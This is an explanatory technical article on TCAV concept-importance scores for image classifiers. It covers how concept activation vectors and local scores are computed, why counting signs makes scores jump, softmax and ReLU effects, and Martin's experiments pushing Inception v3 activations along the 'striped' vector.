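# Do concept-importance scores survive small changes along the concept's own direction?

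## How the importance of a concept is scored

A concept-importance score estimates how much a neural network's output depends on a concept that people have a word for, such as "striped". Suppose an image classifier sorts photographs into a thousand classes, which include "zebra" but not "striped". A concept score for "striped" and "zebra" is meant to show whether stripes move the classifier towards the answer "zebra", away from it, or neither. The best-known way to compute such a score is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Much of the later work on concept-based explanation builds on TCAV.

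### Activations, logits and probabilities

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the input, which for a picture is the list of its pixel values, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. A layer's activation, written a, is the vector of numbers it produces for one input. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge master's thesis that tests TCAV, uses Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. Activations are long. For example, the classifier's layer "mixed9" produces an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, which makes a vector of 131,072 numbers.

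Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The first part, g, runs up to and including the layer, so an input x produces the activation a = g(x). The second part, h, is everything after the layer. Running g and then h gives the same output as running the whole network. An experimenter can therefore change an activation by hand and run only h on the result, without having to find a picture that would have produced the changed activation.

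At the end of h comes one raw number per class, the logit. A logit can take any value, negative ones included. The softmax function then turns all the logits together into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(hₖ) / [exp(h₁) + exp(h₂) + exp(h₃) + …]

Here hₖ is the logit of class k, which can behave quite differently from the class's probability. Suppose there are only two classes, zebra and horse, with logits of 6 and 2. The zebra probability is then 0.982. Raising the zebra logit by 1 raises the probability only to 0.993, because it is already close to 1. If both logits started at 2, the same increase would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.73. The logit and probability can even move in opposite directions. If a change to the activation adds 1 to the original zebra logit and 2 to the horse logit, the zebra probability falls to 0.953.

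### Why saliency maps are not enough

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which gives each pixel a number for its importance to one prediction. Software usually draws the map as a heat map over the picture. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel value, which is how fast the logit (for zebra, say) would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then highlights the pixels that would make the logit rise or fall fastest.

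Such a map shows which parts of a picture influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. A bright patch over a zebra's flank is equally consistent with a network that responds to stripes, to the outline of a horse-like body, or to strong contrast between black and white. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give this ambiguity as a reason for moving to concepts, and add that it remains even when the map describes the model correctly. Each map also covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general has to inspect many maps and form an impression. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs in which the ears are highlighted more brightly in one than in the other, and ask how anyone could use this to work out how important ears are to the class "cat".

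The TCAV researchers also tested the scores against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have relied on the picture and not the caption. TCAV scores followed this ground truth closely. The researchers also showed saliency maps from two of the networks to fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers identified the more important one correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

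This is decent evidence that people misread saliency maps. It is weaker evidence for TCAV, since the workers saw no TCAV scores and the study covered only two kinds of map. Still, it is appealing that an analyst can choose a concept and get a single number for its importance to a whole class. Using such numbers, Kim and colleagues found "red" important for fire engines and "female" important for the class "apron", although the networks they examined had no gender labels.

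### From example pictures to a concept vector

TCAV starts with two sets of pictures. To test the concept "striped", an analyst collects concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, usually random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. The sets can be small. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues showed that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Li's textbook chapter on the method, *Detecting Concepts*, describes an example with 50 pictures in each set and recommends using more.

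The analyst runs g on every picture, keeps the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier has a weight vector w and an offset b, chosen so that, as far as possible, w · a + b is positive for the concept examples and negative for the others. The activations for which this sum is zero form a flat boundary between the groups, and w is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Dividing w by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV), written v, which has length one and represents only the direction of w.

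Any linear classifier can be used. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the groups. Logistic regression is the common alternative. With either classifier, the groups usually overlap a little, and Nicolson and colleagues put the typical accuracy at 80 to 95%.

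*Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats the classifier's accuracy as a measure of how far the network has encoded the concept. If no flat boundary separates striped from random pictures in a layer, that layer has no meaningful direction for stripes. Kim and colleagues found that colours separate well in every layer, while people and objects separate better in the deeper layers. But a layer can encode a concept that the rest of the network doesn't use to predict the class in question. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, therefore treat accuracy as evidence of whether the concept is encoded, and use a further computation, described below, to find out whether the prediction depends on it.

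There is also a way to get a CAV without training anything. Average the activations of the concept examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

v = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the two averages and the bars stand for length. Martin proposed this difference of means for TCAV. Its direction roughly agrees with that of a trained classifier when the two groups form round clouds of similar size. When the clouds are stretched they can part ways, because a classifier may tilt its boundary to get around directions in which the activations vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to stripes, whereas the difference of means simply runs from the middle of one cloud to the middle of the other. It still defines a classifier of sorts (assign each activation to the nearer mean), so one can compute an accuracy for it too. Martin preferred it because it gave steadier results.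 With either method the vector shifts when the analyst draws different negative examples, a problem large enough to need its own section later.

### From the vector to a score

With v in hand, take one zebra picture x and its activation a. Adding a small multiple of v to the activation, a + tv, moves it in the striped direction by a step of size t. Running h on the result shows what happens to the zebra logit. The local concept score S is the rate of that change as the step shrinks to nothing:

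S(x) = lim (t → 0) [hₖ(a + tv) − hₖ(a)] / t = ∇hₖ(a) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ(a) lists the rates at which the zebra logit responds to each number in the activation separately, and it points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. Its dot product with v gives S, the rate at which the logit changes along the striped direction, so each picture requires only one gradient and one dot product, without computing the limit. Since v has length one, S equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and v. As Li points out, the sign of S therefore depends only on that angle. S is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees, which means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit, and negative when the angle is above 90 degrees.

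Kim and colleagues define S on the logit. Martin uses the same formula with the class probability in place of the logit. The two can move in opposite directions, so the same picture can get a positive S under one definition and a negative S under the other.

The TCAV score sums up a class by counting. It is the fraction of the class's inputs for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

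In one of Martin's runs, with the striped CAV at layer mixed9, S was positive for 146 of 150 zebra photographs, a score of about 0.97. Schnoor and colleagues read a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, one near 0.5 as neutral, and one near 0 as mostly negative. Martin also tried the related concept "banded" and got a score of 0 for zebras at mixed9. By definition, this means that S was positive for none of the pictures, but Martin took it to mean that the concept hardly bears on the prediction. Unless S was exactly zero throughout, a step towards "banded" lowered the zebra output, and a concept that consistently lowers the output is still important.

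A small example with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. Let the layer have only two numbers per activation. The striped pictures average (4, 5) and the random ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and so v = (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra pictures then give:

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.2 |
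| 4 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 |
| 5 | (−3.0, −1.5) | −3.0 |

S is positive for four of the five pictures, so the TCAV score is 0.8, even though the average of S is −0.09. TCAV uses only the sign of S, so picture 4, where stripes make almost no difference, counts as much as picture 1, and the strong negative effect in picture 5 counts as a single negative value. If S for picture 5 were −30, the score would still be 0.8. But turning v by nine degrees towards the first axis, to about (0.72, 0.69), makes S for picture 4 slightly negative, and the score drops to 0.6.

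So a TCAV score of 0.8 means that the effect of stripes is positive in 80% of the pictures. It does not mean that the effect is large, or that stripes account for 80% of anything. Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret across a class, and noted that one could use the sizes instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, a 2021 paper on ways to attack these methods, uses the sizes in a "magnitude" TCAV score that averages S over the class. On the five pictures above, the two versions would lead an analyst to opposite conclusions.

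### Telling a concept from chance

Any two sets of images will yield a CAV, even if both are random. A classifier will still find some boundary between them, and the boundary's normal vector will produce a local score for every zebra image and a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore added a significance test. The analyst keeps the concept examples fixed and repeats the procedure with many different sets of random negative examples, typically 500 in their case. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean of the resulting TCAV scores for "striped" differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

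Swapping the two piles reverses the boundary's normal, so v becomes −v and every S changes sign. A TCAV score of 0.7 then becomes 0.3, ignoring any picture for which S is exactly zero. When both piles are random draws from the same source, either order is equally likely, so the scores must average 0.5. In experiments, Martin reports a baseline of 0.51 for random CAVs, and Nicolson and colleagues describe their average as often very close to 0.5.

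Later analysts usually compute that baseline instead of assuming it. They make random CAVs by separating one set of random pictures from another, then test whether the mean score for "striped" differs from the mean score for the random CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs per concept and accept a concept if the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true means were equal, is below 0.01. Li recommends at least ten random sets and a stricter threshold when testing several concepts at once. In Li's example, which uses Inception v3 with ten random sets and a threshold of 0.05, "striped" and "zigzagged" pass for the class "zebra" and "dotted" fails. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that "dotted" got a high TCAV score for zebras in one layer of another network but failed the test.

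An average of 0.5 across random CAVs doesn't mean that each one scores near 0.5, though. If no non-linear operation follows the chosen layer, the gradient of the zebra logit is the same for every picture, so each CAV has the same S for every picture and scores exactly 0 or exactly 1. The random baseline is then 0.5 because half of the random CAVs score 0 and half score 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers for this reason. The test has other weaknesses, which helped motivate the finite-step method described later.

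## What it means for a concept score to be sensitive to a perturbation

"Sensitive" has two meanings in discussions of concept scores. Kim and colleagues call S the "conceptual sensitivity" of a class, so a zebra classifier is sensitive to stripes if a small step along the striped CAV changes the zebra logit. Critics of the method call a score sensitive when it changes after someone alters a detail that shouldn't matter, such as which random photographs serve as negative examples. The first kind of sensitivity is a property of the network, which TCAV exists to measure, while the second is a defect in the explanation. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other, so it helps to check what the experimenter altered and which number changed in each experiment.

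### What the experimenter alters and what changes

An experimenter can alter an activation, an input picture, the examples behind the CAV, or the network's weights. The things that might change as a result are the class output, the local concept score S, the TCAV score and the CAV itself. For a class with n pictures:

| Altered | CAV | Class output | S | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, by a push along v | Same | Changes at the rate S | Changes only if the gradient changes on the way | Changes only if S changes sign for some picture |
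| One input picture | Same | Can change | Can change | Changes by 1/n at most |
| Concept or negative examples | Changes | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Weights | Changes if the analyst re-estimates it | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Altering the examples gives the cleanest test of fragility. The network doesn't use those examples when it classifies a zebra, so swapping a few of them leaves every zebra logit exactly where it was. If the new CAV is v′, S changes only because v does:

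S′ − S = ∇hₖ(a) · (v′ − v)

*ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on auditing which concepts a network relies on, says that small changes to the concept examples can shift CAV-based scores substantially. It says the same of the choice of dataset and of adversarial perturbations of the input, which are small changes that an attacker picks for their large effect. *Concept activation vectors* describes the choice of negative (non-concept) examples as "rather arbitrary" and shows how an attacker could use that choice to try to push the TCAV score towards 0 or 1.

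A change in the CAV and a change in the score are separate measurements. Martin removed concept pictures one at a time and recorded both the cosine similarity between the old and new CAVs and the change in the TCAV score. *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a way to fit concept directions by logistic regression, measures only the stability of the direction, which doesn't establish that the score is stable. It re-estimates the direction 20 times on slightly different data and averages |vᵣ · vₛ| over all pairs. The absolute value treats v and −v as identical, although they give opposite scores. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, because labelled examples normally fix which way v points.

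An analyst may want the score to change when the weights change. For example, a score that was the same for all four of Kim and colleagues' caption-trained networks would have been useless.

*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) shows that the same model can look fragile or stable depending on whether an experimenter measures its class predictions or its concepts. It compares an ordinary image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of concepts and then works out the class from them. The tests used CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, and a second image dataset, RIVAL-10. One kind of perturbation added random noise to a latent representation, and another used a generator to flip concepts. The bottleneck model's class predictions were less robust than the ordinary classifier's, yet its concept layer changed little, even with up to ten concepts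 flipped. That stability may not be a good sign, because an accurate concept layer should have changed considerably if the generator really did flip ten concepts.

### Why a changed output is no evidence of fragility

Suppose an experimenter takes a horse picture, pushes its activation along the striped CAV with a step size of 5, and sees the zebra logit rise from 2 to 5. It is tempting to conclude that the concept explanation is fragile, since a push inside the network changed so much. But S is the rate of exactly this change. Write S(t) for the local concept score at the pushed activation a + tv. The total change in the logit is the sum of S over the whole push:

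hₖ(a + tv) − hₖ(a) = ∫₀ᵗ S(s) ds ≈ t S(0)

If S was 0.6 at the start, a step of 5 should raise the logit by about 3. It did, which supports the score. If the logit had stayed at 2, the experimenter would have had reason to doubt that 0.6 described the network's behaviour over that distance.

Kim and colleagues presented TCAV from the start as a perturbation method that moves data points towards a concept and measures the response. Martin, who also pushed activations along CAVs, set two criteria for a robust version of TCAV. Both require the TCAV score to change little when the examples used to train the CAV change, but they don't require the class output to stay constant.

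Other researchers use pushes to check whether an explanation is any good. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which explains why a network prefers one class to another, calls interventions on concepts a common tool for evaluating explanations. One of its interventions removes a concept from an activation by subtracting the activation's component along the CAV:

a′ = a − (a · v) v

This is a push with t = −(a · v), so the step size differs from picture to picture. The paper then draws deletion curves, for example for the choice between beagle and English foxhound. These curves track the output as the experimenter removes the concepts that an explanation ranks as important, and a large change counts in favour of the explanation.

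A mismatch between the measured change and the one S predicts would count against a score. For example, the logit might fall when S is positive, or rise by 0.1 when S predicts a rise of 3. A mismatch is more worrying after a short push, because S describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a. A push of length 5 is small if activations in the layer have a typical length of 200, but large if their typical length is 2. Nicolson and colleagues therefore scale their pushes to a small multiple of the average activation length in each layer.

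### How the local score changes along the push

The more interesting case is when S itself changes during the push. Let c be the second derivative of the logit along v, which measures how sharply the logit bends in that direction. Near the starting point,

S(t) ≈ S(0) + c t

hₖ(a + tv) ≈ hₖ(a) + S(0) t + ½ c t²

If S(0) and c have opposite signs, S shrinks as the push goes on and changes sign near

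t* = −S(0) / c

If an image has a zebra logit of 6, S(0) = 0.4 and c = −0.2, then S reaches zero at t = 2, where the logit peaks at 6.4. Further steps towards "striped" lower the logit, which returns to 6 at t = 4 and then falls below its starting value, even though the score at the starting point was positive. For an image with the same curvature but S(0) = 0.04, S would change sign at t = 0.2. If S(0) and c have the same sign, S grows in magnitude during the push, and only a push in the opposite direction can change its sign.

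Such a flip is closer to what fragility means, because an analyst would get a different explanation for a nearby activation. But S hasn't made a mistake at either point. More stripes really do raise the logit at one activation and lower it at the other. The mistake would be to take the value at the starting point as a summary of the whole neighbourhood. (The same argument, with pixels in place of activations, helps explain how small input changes can redraw a saliency map.)

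In many image classifiers this curvature is zero almost everywhere, because their layers use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network after the chosen layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit changes linearly. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) credits this observation to Montúfar and colleagues in 2014. The activation space therefore divides into linear regions, one for each pattern of neurons that are on or off. The gradient, and so S, is constant within a region, but S can jump when a push crosses into another.

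A made-up logit with two neurons shows how:

h(t) = 2 · ReLU(1 + 0.5t) − 3 · ReLU(t − 2)

Up to t = 2, only the left-hand neuron is on, and S is 1. Then the other neuron switches on and S drops to 1 − 3 = −2. The logit rises from 2 to 4, then falls back to 2 by t = 3. The second derivative at the starting point is zero, so the curvature formula predicts no change in the sign of S.

How far can a push go before S changes? Let z be a neuron's input including its offset, so that the neuron switches where z = 0. Along v this happens at

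t = −z(a) / (∇z(a) · v)

and S stays constant at least until the smallest positive value of t among the neurons after the chosen layer. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* gives the corresponding distance in whichever direction is shortest, which is the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all neurons. Since v has length one, a push along v can't reach a boundary sooner than that.

That distance tends to be short in large networks. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks, and the number of regions along a straight line grows, in proportion to the number of neurons. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) finds relatively few regions around actual data points when the radius is small. During training, the average distance from these points to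 the nearest boundary first rose and then fell. All three papers study regions in the input space, whereas a push starts at a hidden layer and can cross only the boundaries of neurons in later layers, so their results are a rough guide at best.

Crossing a boundary usually changes S less than in the two-neuron example, because one neuron among thousands contributes little to the logit. Over many crossings, the small jumps in S can add up to a nearly smooth change. The curvature formula then becomes a reasonable approximation again, with c as the average rate at which S changes over the push.

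### A probability can reverse when its logit does not

So far the output has been a logit. Martin's version of S uses the class probability, and software documentation sometimes mixes the two. DEEL-AI's documentation for Xplique, a library of explanation methods, defines S on the logit but describes a positive S as the concept increasing the class probability. Kim's paper also defines S on the logit, but a forum question, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes code from Kim with a comment that the gradient points in the direction that decreases the class probability. If the comment is accurate, that code counts the signs of probability slopes.

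The difference is easiest to see when all logits change in straight lines, as they do within one linear region. Let uⱼ be the slope of logit j along v. The logarithm of the probability of class k is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials, and differentiating it gives

dpₖ/dt = pₖ (uₖ − Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ)

The sum Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ is the average of the classes' slopes, weighted by their current probabilities. A class gains probability only while its logit rises faster than this average. The average never falls during the push, because its rate of change is the variance of the slopes, Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ)², which cannot be negative. As the classes with the fastest-rising logits take up more of the probability, the average moves towards their slopes.

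Consider three classes A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 and slopes of 1, 2 and 0:

| Step size t | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | S for A, on the logit | S for A, on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.23 |

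At first A gains probability from C, whose logit doesn't rise. B starts with little probability, but its logit rises fastest. A's probability peaks when B and C are equally likely, which happens when 0.05 e²ᵗ = 0.35, or t = (ln 7)/2 ≈ 0.97. After that, A loses more to B than it gains from C. A's logit score stays at 1 throughout, so an analyst who reads it as "this concept makes A more probable" will be right only up to t ≈ 0.97.

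With linear logits, each probability can reverse only once, from rising to falling, because the average slope can rise above the class's own slope but never drop back below it. With only two classes, it can't reverse, because the formula becomes dp₁/dt = p₁p₂(u₁ − u₂), whose sign depends only on which slope is larger. A two-class model can still reverse if its logits are nonlinear, for the reasons in the previous subsection.

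The formula also shows what happens to the size of S. With r as the average slope of the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities, it reads

dpₖ/dt = pₖ (1 − pₖ)(uₖ − r)

The factor pₖ(1 − pₖ) is at most 0.25 and is close to zero when pₖ is near 0 or 1. At pₖ = 0.99, it is about 0.01. So when the network classifies a picture as a zebra with high probability, a concept score computed from that probability can be tiny even if stripes strongly affect the logits.

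### Why counting signs makes some scores jump

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S for each picture. If a perturbation of any kind changes S by at most δ for every picture in the class, the sign can change only for pictures that had |S| ≤ δ before the perturbation. The TCAV score therefore changes by no more than the share of such pictures in the class.

Suppose 100 zebra pictures have a TCAV score of 0.90, and an alteration has δ = 0.1. If only three pictures have S within 0.1 of zero, the score stays between 0.87 and 0.93. If 60 have S between 0 and 0.1, it could drop to 0.30. The score can change more in the second case because more pictures have S near zero, even though the alteration is no larger.

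When v changes, a large S doesn't guarantee that its sign will stay the same, because the sign depends only on the angle between v and the gradient. In the previous section's example of five zebra pictures, picture 4's gradient is 82 degrees from v, so turning v by nine degrees was enough to flip the sign of its S. No other picture's gradient was within ten degrees of a right angle to v. Multiplying picture 4's gradient by 100 would raise its S from 0.04 to 4, but the same turn would still flip the sign.

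*RAPTOR* reports a median similarity between re-estimated directions of 0.90 for its own method and 0.81 for a version with fixed regularization, averaged across layers. These correspond to angles of about 26 and 36 degrees. The angle between v and the gradient, which determines the vote, usually changes much less than v itself, because a random turn in a space with thousands of dimensions is mostly at right angles to any particular gradient.

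Better estimates of v don't always steady the count. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the CAV and of S falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to a tenth. In most of their settings, though, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off. They attribute this largely to "borderline points", pictures with S at or near zero. Schnoor and colleagues describe a single vote with a simple model, in which the estimated S follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive vote is then

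P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If μ/σ is 0.1, the probability of a positive vote is 0.84 with 100 examples and 0.999 with 900. If μ is zero it stays at 0.5 forever, and the variance of the vote stays at 0.25, the highest possible for any number between 0 and 1.

This can cause trouble even when μ/σ is only close to zero. At μ/σ = 0.01, the vote is positive with a probability of only 0.57 at N = 300, the largest number of random examples in Wenkmann and Garreau's main experiments. Raising that probability to 0.98 would take about 40,000 examples. The borderline votes also don't average out across a class, because every picture shares the same v, and a slightly different v can flip many of the votes together. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that the covariance between borderline points doesn't shrink as the estimate of v improves.

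Concept scores are appealing partly because a concept that the model doesn't use should get a low importance score, since, according to *ICON decomposition*, the gradient barely responds to it. Counting signs also removes this property, because the TCAV score is 1 even if S is only 0.0001 for every picture. Martin found a case of this at mixed10, the last mixed layer of Inception v3. He replaced the 150 zebra pictures with images of pure noise and got the same TCAV score for "striped", although the values of S were distributed very differently. The softmax formula probably explains this. Only averaging and one linear layer separate mixed10 from the logits, so the logits are linear in the mixed10 activations. A noise image has a zebra probability near zero, which makes S tiny, but S is still positive whenever the zebra logit rises faster than the average of the other logits.

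Martin's remedy was to count only pictures with S above a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.05 removed almost all of the noise images and none of the zebras' signal. He also suggested setting the threshold automatically, at the mean of S for random CAVs plus two standard deviations. This deals with noise around zero, but the count still jumps when a picture's S crosses the threshold. If S is measured on a probability scale, the threshold could also exclude pictures that the model classifies confidently. At a zebra probability of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.05, the zebra slope would have to exceed the other classes' average by about 5 for the picture to count.

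Schnoor and colleagues instead replace each vote by Φ(S/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of that picture's S across re-estimated CAVs. A clearly positive S still counts as nearly 1 and a clearly negative one as nearly 0, while an S near zero counts as about a half. One can also average S itself, as in the magnitude score of *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for a software library that implements TCAV, mentions both signs and magnitudes as options. For the five zebra pictures, with an assumed τ of 0.2 throughout, the nine-degree turn has these effects:

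| Way of combining S | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of positive signs | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Soft votes, Φ(S/τ) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Average of S | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Both alternatives remove the jump, but each has a drawback. A single extreme picture can dominate the average, which would be about −5.5 if S for picture 5 were −30. Soft votes limit the influence of any one picture but require an estimate of τ, which describes only the uncertainty from estimating v. If the logit curves along v, S can go from clearly positive to clearly negative during a push, and the soft vote then falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

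## What happens when activations are pushed along a concept vector

Martin's Cambridge thesis, supervised by Adrian Weller, contains the most direct early test of such pushes. Martin took activations from layer mixed9 of Inception v3, added t times the "striped" CAV, ran the rest of the network on the result and recorded the probability of "zebra". He made long pushes from pictures of other things, such as skies and horses, and looked closely at very short pushes from pictures of zebras.

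### Long pushes from sky and horse pictures

Martin used 50 pictures from a texture database as examples of "striped" and random ImageNet photographs as negative examples. He first pushed the activations of sky pictures, using a range of step sizes t for each one. He plotted the results with principal component analysis, which projects the activations onto the two directions in which they vary most. At t = 20, the sky activations had moved from the cluster of random photographs into the cluster of striped pictures. The zebra probability rose steadily for every picture, kept rising past t = 20 for nearly all of them, and approached 1.

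The movement in the plot shows less than it seems to. The classifier behind the CAV computes w · a + b, and a push of size t along v adds t‖w‖ to that sum, so a large enough push moves any activation to the striped side, whatever the network does with it. The plot also shows only two of 131,072 dimensions, and in every direction perpendicular to v the activation is still that of a sky picture.

The rise in zebra probability is better evidence, because the CAV is built without using the network's zebra output. But Martin noticed that many of the striped pictures used to build it showed zebra-like stripes, and that these formed their own group in the plot, so the vector may point partly towards zebra coats rather than stripes in general.

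Martin doesn't say in the thesis whether he scaled the CAV to length one for these pushes, so the length of a step of 20 is unclear. If he did, 20 is fairly modest compared with the average distance of about 75 he measured between the striped activations and their mean at the preceding layer, mixed8.

Martin then pushed the activations of 50 horse pictures along the same vector. Some pictures needed a much smaller push than others to change from "horse" to "zebra". He reports that the average step was longer when the starting pictures had less to do with zebras.

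A more recent paper on finding concept directions in vision networks, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), reports similarly sensible results for a single photograph, which the network classifies as "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing the "road" concept from the relevant patches of the activation left the predicted class unchanged, but adding "building" to those patches changed it to an outdoor apartment building, at 22%. Replacing the building in the picture with "airplane" gave "runway", at 57%.

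### Why the sky vector leads to "ear"

In Martin's experiments, a long enough push along a CAV for "sky" changed the predicted class of every starting picture to "ear", which in ImageNet means the seed head of a cereal plant, such as an ear of maize. He mentions that some other CAVs also led to seemingly unrelated classes.

Under softmax, if the logits change linearly, the class whose logit rises fastest ends up with nearly all the probability, even if other logits rise almost as fast. Suppose an image starts with a logit of 9 for "airliner" and 0 for "ear", and each unit of push adds 0.5 to the first and 0.6 to the second. After 60 units, "ear" has only 5% of the probability that the two classes share. They are level at 90 units, and at 120 "ear" has 95%. The push raises the "airliner" logit almost as fast as the "ear" logit throughout, but the final probabilities don't show this. ImageNet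 has no class for sky, so the winner had to be some other class.

That leaves the fact that the winner was the same for every starting picture. Inception v3 uses ReLU, so a straight push eventually enters a last linear region and stays there. From then on each logit follows

hₖ(a + tv) = cₖ + uₖt

where cₖ depends on the starting picture but uₖ doesn't. The slope uₖ is the logit that the later layers would give for the input v alone if all their constant offsets were zero. After a very long push, the original activation and the offsets are negligible next to tv. The class with the largest uₖ therefore wins from any starting point, unless two classes tie exactly.

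The same reasoning applies to stripes. If "zebra" has the largest uₖ for the striped vector, then sky pictures, horse pictures and pictures of anything else must all reach a zebra probability near 1. So the sky and horse pushes are not two independent confirmations that stripes lead to zebras. Their common endpoint reflects one fact about the vector, although it is a fact worth having, since the network could have ended on any of a thousand classes. What depends on the picture is the length of push required. In the last linear region, "zebra" overtakes "horse" at

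t = (c_horse − c_zebra) / (u_zebra − u_horse)

A picture that starts with a bigger lead for "horse" needs a longer push, which fits the spread that Martin saw.

Martin didn't report a control that pushed the sky pictures along random vectors of the same length. Those vectors would also have sent the pictures to some class, and comparing the step sizes would show whether an unusually small step along the striped vector is enough to reach "zebra".

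A push can also be stopped before it reaches such extremes. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, push misclassified pictures along combinations of CAVs until the network classifies them correctly. They cap each concept at the largest amount found in the examples used to learn it, and they don't allow adding a concept that the picture already contains. They note that adding an infinite amount of redness may not mean anything. The endpoint "ear" may be an artefact of pushing too far, since Martin's limit has no such cap.

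### Small steps from zebra pictures

For the short pushes, Martin used 150 zebra photographs from ImageNet, most of which started with a zebra probability above 0.9. He pushed their activations along the striped CAV, then looked more closely at steps between 0 and 1. Most of the probabilities rose, although some dipped briefly first. The local concept score S for each photograph is here the slope of the zebra probability as the step shrinks to zero. In this run, mentioned earlier, S was positive for 146 of the 150 photographs, which gives a TCAV score of 0.97 (the thesis prints 0.98).

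Martin also computed the score from the gradient and the dot product with v, and got the same result. This agreement is a useful check on the code but provides little evidence about robustness, because both methods calculate the same derivative.

For some pictures, the probability dipped before it rose. If logits change in straight lines, a falling probability can't start rising again, so the logits for these pictures must have bent on the way. Such bends can arise in the block of convolutions with ReLU between mixed9 and the output. For these pictures, the local score S changed from negative to positive during the push. Martin doesn't say how many pictures dipped, and the changes favoured the concept, but they show that S isn't constant along the vector.

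### What the curves imply about the score

Martin tracked the class probability but didn't recompute the TCAV score at the pushed activations, so the thesis has no curve of the score against t. The probability curves still give part of it. His S is the slope of the probability curve, so the TCAV score at step t is the fraction of curves that are rising at that step.

On this reading, the sky pushes imply a score close to 1 throughout, since nearly every curve kept rising. The score for the zebra pictures starts at 0.97 and should move towards 1 as the dips end. The fraction of positive signs therefore seems to change little when activations are pushed along the concept's own vector, at least for stripes and zebras at this layer.

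The size of S can't survive in the same way. A probability has an upper limit of 1, and the total of S over the whole push equals the change in probability. A zebra picture that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, so over a push of 20 its average S is at most 0.0025. Suppose the zebra logit of such a picture gains 0.5 on its rivals with each unit of push:

| Step size t | Zebra probability | S, on the probability | Vote in the TCAV score |
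|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.024 | Positive |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.002 | Positive |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 | Positive |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | Positive |

S shrinks by a factor of about 20,000 while the vote stays the same. An average of S over the class would fall almost to zero, and so would Martin's version of the score, which counts only slopes above a threshold. An analyst could report that the concept's importance had collapsed or that it hadn't changed, depending on which summary they chose. The last row of the table shows why Schnoor and colleagues call the all-or-nothing vote overconfident.

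Near a probability of 1, softmax multiplies the slope along every direction by the same small factor. This shrinks S without bringing the gradient any closer to a right angle with v, so a slightly different CAV is no more likely to flip the sign of S and change the vote than it was when S was larger. However, rounding errors may matter once S is this small.

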